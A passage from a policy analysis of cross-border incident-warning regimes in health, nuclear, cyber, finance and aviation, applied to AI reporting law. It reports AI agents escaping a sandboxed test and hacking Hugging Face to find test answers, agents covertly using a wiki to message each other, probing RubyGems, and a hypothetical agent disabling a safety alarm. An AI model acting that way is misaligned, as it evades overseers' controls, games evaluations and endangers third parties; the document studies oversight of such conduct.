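The convention leaves the most important judgement to the state where the accident happens. It does not define "radiological safety significance" or specify how many hours "forthwith" allows. It also does not require a state to report a near miss, such as a meltdown that operators narrowly prevented, if no release was likely. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender marks it as confidential. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but can opt out of both when they join the convention.

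The biggest test came on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Japan informed the IAEA the same day, so other countries did not have to learn of the accident by detecting radiation. But the IAEA later reported that communication with Japan's contact point was difficult at first. It improved after the agency's head visited Tokyo and posted liaison officers there. Japanese officials were themselves struggling to understand what was happening in the reactors, so a stricter duty to notify would not have produced much better data.

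Foreign governments judged the danger for themselves. The US advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, whereas Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. In April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had not received proper notice. Japanese officials thought the water was not radioactive enough to harm other countries. A neighbour could easily disagree, but the convention gave South Korea no right to decide whether the release was harmful.

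### Dangers that other countries can measure

Radiation is hard to hide because every country can look for it. Sensitive detectors can pick up amounts far too small to hurt anyone. The mix of radioactive substances helps experts identify the source, and weather records help them trace the wind back to it. After Fukushima, a monitoring network built to detect nuclear tests found traces across the northern hemisphere within about two weeks. American aircraft measured the contamination in Japan directly.

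A state doesn't always admit to a release that other countries have detected. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected Mayak, a Russian nuclear site, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were harmless, so a state could have argued that the convention did not apply. Other countries learned roughly where the release happened but not what had gone wrong.

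A country has more reason to report an outbreak when others are likely to discover it anyway. Suppose that a country loses 10 units of trade and tourism if it reports an outbreak. If it stays silent and others find out, it loses the same 10 and another 15 because they stop trusting it. If they never find out, it loses nothing. When the chance of discovery is *p*, the average loss from staying silent is 25*p*, so the country loses less by reporting if *p* is above 10/25, or 40 per cent.

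If other countries showed restraint and halved the loss from reporting to 5, the loss from being discovered would be 20 and the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the help a country may receive after it reports. But they suggest two ways to encourage honesty: punishing the reporter less and making silence easier to detect. The health rules have had more success with the second. Other governments have often ignored WHO's advice on travel, but WHO picks up unofficial reports. In the nuclear case, a large radiation leak would bring *p* close to 1.

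Some AI dangers are also visible from abroad. Once a developer releases a model worldwide, researchers in any country can test whether it helps with a dangerous task. If an AI agent breaks into foreign computers, the victims may find traces in their logs, although they may not be able to tell that the intruder was an AI or who developed it. A regulator that hides such a problem therefore risks being found out.

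A discovery inside a laboratory is harder to detect from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither method reveals what a model running there can do. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, no foreign government could have measured from outside how good it was at finding software flaws. If the chance of detection is only 10 per cent, silence in the example above leads to an average loss of 2.5 units, compared with 10 for reporting. Information about a model's abilities mostly gets out through people such as employees, outside testers and journalists. An international body with WHO's power to ask governments about unofficial reports could use what these people disclose, but only if the law protects them when they speak.

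The nuclear convention also lets a country with no nuclear industry ask the IAEA to study how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system, if that country borders a nuclear state outside the convention. A similar service for AI could help countries without frontier developers test released models themselves.

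## Fast alerts and near-miss reports: cybersecurity and aviation

Notifications of outbreaks and nuclear accidents go between governments, and a minister may want to read them first. In cybersecurity and aviation, most warnings pass between technical offices that deal with similar problems every week. These offices can warn one another within hours, partly because they have agreed in advance on deadlines, labels and forms. They also collect reports of near misses, which the nuclear convention mostly doesn't cover.

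### Europe's two cyber networks

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) helps organisations deal with cyberattacks and technical failures. Every EU country has at least one, and together they form the CSIRTs network. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) lists early warnings among the subjects on which the network is meant to develop cooperation. Its members exchange information about incidents, near misses, threats and software flaws. According to the Commission, a member that may be affected by an incident can also ask the others to discuss it.

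EU-CyCLONe connects the national authorities that manage cyber crises. It began in 2020 and gained a legal basis in January 2023, according to *EU CyCLONe*, published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If attackers shut down hospitals in four countries, the incident response teams in the CSIRTs Network would exchange the technical traces the attackers left, while EU-CyCLONe's members would work out which services were failing and what ministers had to decide. ENISA provides the secretariat for both networks.

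### Reporting in stages

The first report of an incident can be quick or complete, but rarely both. In the NIS2 directive, the European Union (2022) dealt with this by asking for several reports. The directive covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Suppose one of them, a Dutch cloud company, discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers have disabled part of its service. It owes its national authorities three reports:

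- by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected;
- by 9 a.m. on Thursday, a notification with a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces it has found;
- within a month of that notification, a final report on the likely cause and the repairs.

The national team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks. Reporting doesn't by itself increase the company's liability. Both rules give companies more reason to report early.

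An incident counts as significant if it has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe disruption or considerable damage. Companies therefore have to report some events that have not yet caused harm. An electricity company might have had to report that its AI agent switched off the alarm, although this would not have met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

The rules for warning other countries are less strict. The national office must inform other affected countries and ENISA "without undue delay", but the directive sets no time limit in hours. The office must also protect the company's commercial interests. The directive works only through national law, and in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for adopting the necessary laws, the Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not finished doing so.

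The EU has a more direct method for flaws in products. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours through a single platform. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 as the platform's expected launch date. The national team that receives the warning must pass it to the teams in the other EU countries where the manufacturer sells the product, though it can delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer names those countries, so officials don't have to guess who needs the warning. A similar rule would have helped Country B in the case of the switched-off alarm.

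### The Traffic Light Protocol

A team that receives a warning has to know whom it may tell. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains a simple set of labels for this purpose. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four of them, and one has a stricter variant:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
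| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

For a national team, "clients" include the organisations it is responsible for protecting. INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, guidance from Spain's cybersecurity institute, recommends putting the label in an email's subject line and again directly before the information. Country A could have sent this message about the switched-off alarm:

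> **Subject: TLP:AMBER – AI maintenance agent switches off alarm**
>
> TLP:AMBER. On 3 March an AI agent at an electricity company switched off an overheating alarm that was interrupting its work. Nobody was hurt. We do not yet know the cause. Companies using version 4.2 of the agent should remove its access to alarm settings and check whether any alarms are off. Please tell us what you find.
>
> End of TLP:AMBER information.

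Country B's national team could forward this message to its electricity companies but not to a newspaper. If Country A had chosen TLP:RED, the official who opened the email could not have told even the companies. With TLP:GREEN, security specialists elsewhere could have looked for the same fault in other industries, but more people could have leaked it.

The Traffic Light Protocol's labels aren't legally binding, so the sender's main remedy if a recipient breaks the rules is to stop sharing information with it. The labels also limit who may see information, but not how a recipient may use it. A regulator could use an AMBER warning to open a case against the company involved, unless the sender had added a restriction. The IOSCO memoranda do address how information may be used, so an AI network would probably need both kinds of rule.

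### How much members share

ENISA reports that platform use in 2025 was 81.3 per cent in the CSIRTs network and 63.4 per cent in EU-CyCLONe, against a target of 60 per cent. These figures do not show how much teams share, since a team can use a platform just to read what others post. Contributions to ENISA's quarterly joint assessment of cyber threats are better evidence of sharing. In 2025, 24 of the 27 member states contributed, up from 11 the year before. However, a quarterly report is too slow to serve as an early warning.

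ENISA also asked 660 recipients about its reports. Only 49 answered, and they rated the reports 3.9 out of 5 for timeliness. EU-CyCLONe (2026) has assessed its own work in a report to the EU institutions, but that report is marked for officials only. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings either network sends, or how many arrive in time.

In its January 2026 review, the European Commission concluded that ENISA did not support cooperation between countries efficiently enough or give them a consolidated European picture. Staffing was part of the problem, as ENISA filled only 74 to 90 per cent of its posts between 2017 and 2023, according to the Commission's evaluation. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* describes a proposal to give the agency more tasks, including issuing early alerts on cyber threats. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council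 still had to negotiate the proposal, according to ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals. Countries that hope to join the EU are in a weaker position. EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026) describes information-sharing between them and the EU as insufficient.

The US has published more detailed figures about a service called Automated Indicator Sharing. It distributes technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address that the attackers use, to companies, agencies and some foreign partners. Computers pass these on in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an inspector general's review, gives these totals:

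| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 135 | 105 |
| Indicators shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 10.3 million |

FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the 93 per cent fall to 2022 happened partly because one federal participant stopped sharing. The recovery came mostly from one security company, which supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. A network with a hundred members can therefore depend on one of them. An AI network that relied on the US for most of its warnings would have the same weakness.

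Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. An earlier review found that most of the indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them, according to Defense One (2022). A security engineer can block a suspicious address without context, but needs it to tell whether the attack is a nuisance or a reason to shut down a hospital's network.

### Thresholds and common forms

Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It relies on numbers where NIS2 relies on words like "severe". The rules under DORA use six criteria. Two of them, damage to reputation and loss of data, depend mostly on judgement. The other four have numerical thresholds, including these:

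| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10 per cent of those using the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Time | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in a service that supports a critical function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

A firm must report an incident as major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six criteria. A successful malicious break-in to those services is enough by itself if it could lead to data loss. The firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The EU's financial supervisory authorities then assess whether regulators in other member states need to know, and tell them if so.

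DORA also requires firms to treat recurring small failures as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Suppose a bank's payment system fails three times in five months, apparently for the same reason. Each failure lasts 50 minutes and costs €45,000, so none reaches a threshold. Together they last 150 minutes and cost €135,000, which exceeds two thresholds, so the bank has to report them.

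This rule would be valuable for AI, where an agent may cause the same minor problem repeatedly. But under DORA, each firm adds up only its own incidents. If an AI agent causes one small failure at each of 50 banks, no bank has anything to add up. Someone who can see all 50 reports has to group them, and the reports have to be similar enough to compare.

The FSB created a common form for this kind of comparison. BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that financial authorities had developed their reporting rules separately, so an international bank might have to describe one failure in several ways. FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (2025) defines 87 items of information. Only 19 are essential in the first report, rising to 33 in the intermediate report and 48 in the final one. The other 39 are optional.

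Suppose regulators in Japan, Canada and Germany each receive a report from a bank whose payment system failed. If each regulator uses its own form, one may record the supplier's name, another only the type of software, and the third neither. If all three forms have the same fields, including the supplier's name, a computer can find within seconds that the banks use the same supplier.

The benefit depends on how many countries adopt the format. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025) points out that national regulators can decide how much of it to use, if any. GFMA (2024), which represents large financial firms, worried that its members would have to keep their old processes for some countries and build new ones for others. The FSB (2025) tried to make adoption easier by letting authorities phase the format in and combine it with their existing systems.

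### Accident investigation without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944 sets worldwide rules on who investigates an aviation accident and who learns the results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, keeps the annex up to date. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. Each of them may send a representative to take part.

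Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Police and courts can investigate who is to blame, but only separately. The annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, because a pilot who expects her words to be read out at a trial will tell investigators less. A court or other designated authority can still order their release if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

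Investigators should publish a final report within a year if they can. They may send safety recommendations to authorities in other countries, which have 90 days to say what they will do or why they will not act. This resembles the ESRB's "act or explain" rule.

Regulators can't wait a year to warn one another about an urgent danger. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 belonging to the American airline JetBlue suddenly pitched downwards on a flight from Mexico to New Jersey, injuring several passengers. Airbus, based in France, concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers. On 28 November it told airlines to change the software or the hardware on about 6,000 aircraft. The same day the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, made the repair compulsory with an emergency airworthiness directive, and regulators elsewhere issued or adopted similar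 orders. By 1 December, airlines had fewer than 100 aircraft left to fix.

The alert travelled quickly because aviation authorities know who needs such alerts. When a country registers an aircraft type, it tells the country responsible for the design, which then sends it safety information about that type. The registering country decides what its airlines must do, and can find each aircraft by its serial number.

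### Confidential reports of near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about the near miss. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such events, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Its analysts remove identifying details before they add a report to the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it.

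Pilots have a further reason to report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent a report to NASA within ten days.

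The FAA can still record the violation. This protection gives honest pilots a good reason to spend twenty minutes filling out a form, but is too narrow to be of much use to reckless ones. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

These reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Airline pilots send most of them. Pilots are also more likely to report a mistake that the FAA may already have seen on radar, such as flying at the wrong altitude, because that is when they need the protection. Suppose pilots report 60 per cent of 1,000 altitude errors and 10 per cent of 3,000 errors in setting up their instruments. The database will contain 600 altitude errors and 300 instrument errors, so the rarer problem will look twice as common. NASA also doesn't verify most reports. But one good report can reveal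 a danger that nobody had considered.

Britain has had a similar programme since 1982, and several other countries have followed. The EU also requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report, within 72 hours, many kinds of events that could have endangered an aircraft. The law protects them from punishment except in cases such as gross negligence. Compulsory reporting collects near misses that people would rather not disclose, while confidential reporting may produce franker accounts of why they happened.

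### Where the system failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX kept pitching down during a flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motors that were moving the tail surface and landed safely, but their written report left out the most important symptoms and what they had done about them. Engineers cleared the aircraft to fly again, and the next morning it crashed into the sea with another crew, killing 189 people.

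Software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Pilots knew nothing about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the FAA's work in 2019 found that the agency did not fully understand the final design. Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft, so their own decisions were based on the same incomplete understanding.

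Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that other countries could adopt. The directive told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, but did not mention MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

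China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU the day after that, and the US on 13 March. Foreign regulators had stopped waiting for the US, which was supposed to warn them. EASA then insisted on examining the redesigned flight controls itself, and approved the aircraft's return ten weeks after the FAA did.

In November 2018, the alert system worked as intended in that a directive reached regulators around the world within days, but it left out information they needed to judge the danger. A foreign regulator that knew about both MCAS and the FAA's estimate might well have grounded the aircraft before the second crash.

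### How well the aviation model fits AI

Singapore, among others, has held up aviation as a model for AI safety. Airlines in many countries fly the same types of aircraft, much as companies in many countries use the same AI models. But regulators certify an aircraft type before it carries passengers and have to approve significant changes to it, whereas an AI developer can change a model several times a year without changing its name. Customers then add their own instructions, data and tools, so the same agent may behave quite differently at two electricity companies. A warning about an AI model therefore has to specify the version and how the customer was using it.

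AI failures can also be hard to reproduce, because a model may respond differently to the same request. Suppose an agent switches off an alarm once in every 10,000 jobs. If investigators repeat the job 1,000 times, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. They need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Computers can run that many in parallel, an advantage over aviation, where nobody can repeat a crash. But investigators need the original model and a record of what it was doing, and the developer may have replaced the model and deleted the record.

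AI models are sometimes easier to repair than aircraft. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change it for every customer on the same day, without waiting for regulators in dozens of countries. The change may alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, so somebody has to test the model again. Downloaded copies are harder to repair than aircraft, because no register shows who has them.

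A confidential reporting system for AI would need a different incentive. The FAA can offer not to take action against a pilot's licence, but engineers at AI companies usually have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for revealing company secrets, so protection from their employer would matter more than a waiver from a regulator. Users are a less reliable source than pilots because a clerk may never notice that an AI agent has changed a record, while a flight crew usually knows when it has nearly crashed.

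Cybersecurity is in some ways a closer match for AI than aviation is, because its warnings already concern software that changes every few weeks. Specialists give each publicly known flaw an identification number, so teams in Brazil and Japan know they are discussing the same one. Regulators could number dangerous AI behaviours in a similar way. But a software flaw usually has a definite location in the code and disappears once a programmer corrects it, whereas an AI model's tendency to switch off alarms may have no such location and could reappear in the next version or in a competitor's model.

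## What AI developers must report to national authorities

A developer usually knows more about its models' failures than any government does, so a warning network depends heavily on what the law makes developers disclose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI agent has escaped its control.

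### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it began.

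An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 gives no deadline in days, but developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, agree to specific ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within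 60 days of resolving it.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks, review their safety frameworks and update their reports on each model. The AI Office receives these reports, so it might learn of a near miss indirectly, but probably too late to warn anyone.

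The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can require developers to reduce a risk, ask them to withdraw a model in serious cases, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, medical devices or the safety of the electricity supply. The company that supplies the system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where it happened. The company must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report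 first. The national authority must then notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken any action.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as a way to create "an early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The Commission originally planned for the duty to apply from August 2026. The EU then postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so in practice reporting will begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

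The postponed rules also include a broader duty that could cover some near misses. A company must stop using a high-risk system, and tell the supplier and the national authority, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. In the invented case of the switched-off alarm, the electricity company might have had to report the agent under this rule. The supplier has a similar duty when it learns of such a risk.

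### American states and China

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also report incidents. A large developer that fails to report one can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

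New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses the same definition of an incident, as does Illinois's SB 315. New York's reports will go to a new office called DIGIT. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that these rules leave out many of the people who might see a failure. A developer that releases a model's weights can't observe what happens on other people's computers, so the paper calls for companies further along the supply chain to report as well.

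China handles AI incidents mainly through its content and cybersecurity rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to remove any illegal content they discover, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Illegal content includes political speech that the government bans, so many of these reports would be of little use to a foreign safety regulator.

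Separate Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of computer networks to report significant cybersecurity incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other companies within four. These deadlines are much shorter than those in Europe or the US. But neither set of Chinese rules clearly covers a model that deceives its developer during a test without producing illegal content or damaging a network.

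| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First report due | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Developers that signed | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Authority where the incident happened | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
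| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China, generative AI rules | Companies serving the public | Competent authorities | Promptly | August 2023 |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Network operators | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities | 1 to 4 hours | November 2025 |

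### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI internally tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had turned off some safeguards and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to do this.

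Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Requiring developers to report incidents could not have produced the first warning, because the victim noticed the attack before the developer did.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

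SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
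2. It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
3. The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agents had escaped their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may have used every method they could find without trying to hide anything. The second condition was probably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy. The incident showed that the agents were capable hackers, but most improvements in AI make agents more capable, and a break-in at Hugging Face falls far short of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets such conditions, so the law shouldn't require the answer before a report is made.

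The European rules were more favourable to reporting, though lawyers disagree about whether they required OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code, which OpenAI had signed, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable. The Commission's guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. The attack arguably falls outside the Act's own definition of a serious incident, because it killed or injured nobody, left critical infrastructure running and did no clear serious harm to property or fundamental rights.

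A second dispute is whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident therefore probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports OpenAI's statement that the model chiefly responsible was the one it had never released. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act's definition of such testing suggests a planned trial, which this was not.

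*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. One of the Act's recitals supports this view, saying that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, recitals explain the Act's purpose and create no duties by themselves, so a court may eventually have to settle the question. Until then, if an unreleased model escapes during a test and does little damage, its developer could plausibly decide that it doesn't have to report the escape to the AI Office.

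The deadlines also differ. Suppose OpenAI learned of the break-in on 16 July and every set of rules covered it. The Code would have required a report by 21 July and SB 53 by 31 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 19 July if its law had already applied. A foreign company using the same kind of isolated environment might have wanted the warning on the first day.

### What the EU did with the report

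The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and asked for more. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

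Other incidents show how much still depends on the developer's judgement. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Next Web reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Later that month, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

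A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. Outsiders found both the wiki and the RubyGems activity, so a regulator that waited for the company to report would have learned of them late or not at all.

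### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, meant mainly for US states and the EU:

1. Developers should have to report near misses.
2. The rules should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses should lead to independent investigations.
4. Investigators should have more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible.
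5. The law should specify what data developers must keep.
6. Governments should try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Developers should plan repairs, authorities should check that they make them, and the whole industry should learn the lessons.

The first two would have removed most of the doubt about the Hugging Face incident. The agents did limited damage but could have done much more, and they escaped during a test. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which knew, five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, that an AI agent had attacked it. Rules on data would stop developers from deleting the records that investigators need.

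Independent investigations would probably burden developers the most. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI found that the investigations' limited scope left important questions unanswered. Those Arnold and Llerena list include how hard the isolated environment was to escape, whether the test instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. A foreign regulator would need those answers to judge whether developers in its own country faced the same danger.

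Companies have several objections to wider reporting. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, urged the EU to concentrate on serious harms and align the new rules with existing laws (BSA, *EU*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper reports that many companies criticise the definition of a serious incident because important terms are vague or undefined. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, describes the Commission's draft reporting template for high-risk systems as extensive and warns of short deadlines.

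The complaint about overlapping laws is reasonable. If an AI agent breaks into a European hospital and copies patient records, the hospital may have to warn its cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, while the developer may have to report to the AI Office within five days. HSF Kramer notes that the data protection duty applies even without a human attacker. A common form like the one financial authorities have developed could reduce the duplication.

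A near-miss rule could also give the authorities more reports than they can handle, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and might have to report every instance. The law could narrow the duty by requiring an immediate report only if an agent gets past a safeguard meant to contain it or reaches somebody else's computers. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine and anonymise the findings. They also suggest letting a company send a brief notice first if a full report would interfere with the repair.

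Fear of publicity is harder to deal with. A company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet, and a badly designed duty can make a developer less willing to look for problems. If the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, for example, the developer can avoid it by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for the assessments. The Commission has tried to reduce the fear by accepting that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This is much weaker than the protection American pilots get for reporting to NASA, because the AI Office can still fine the developer for what its report reveals.

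The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, seems to accept that some reporting is necessary. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for promptly notifying the right people of useful information. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which events to report and how much companies must reveal.

### Whether an authority may pass a report abroad

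Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, including what developers report under Article 55. But it also contains a gateway. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may give confidential information to a regulator outside the EU if:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
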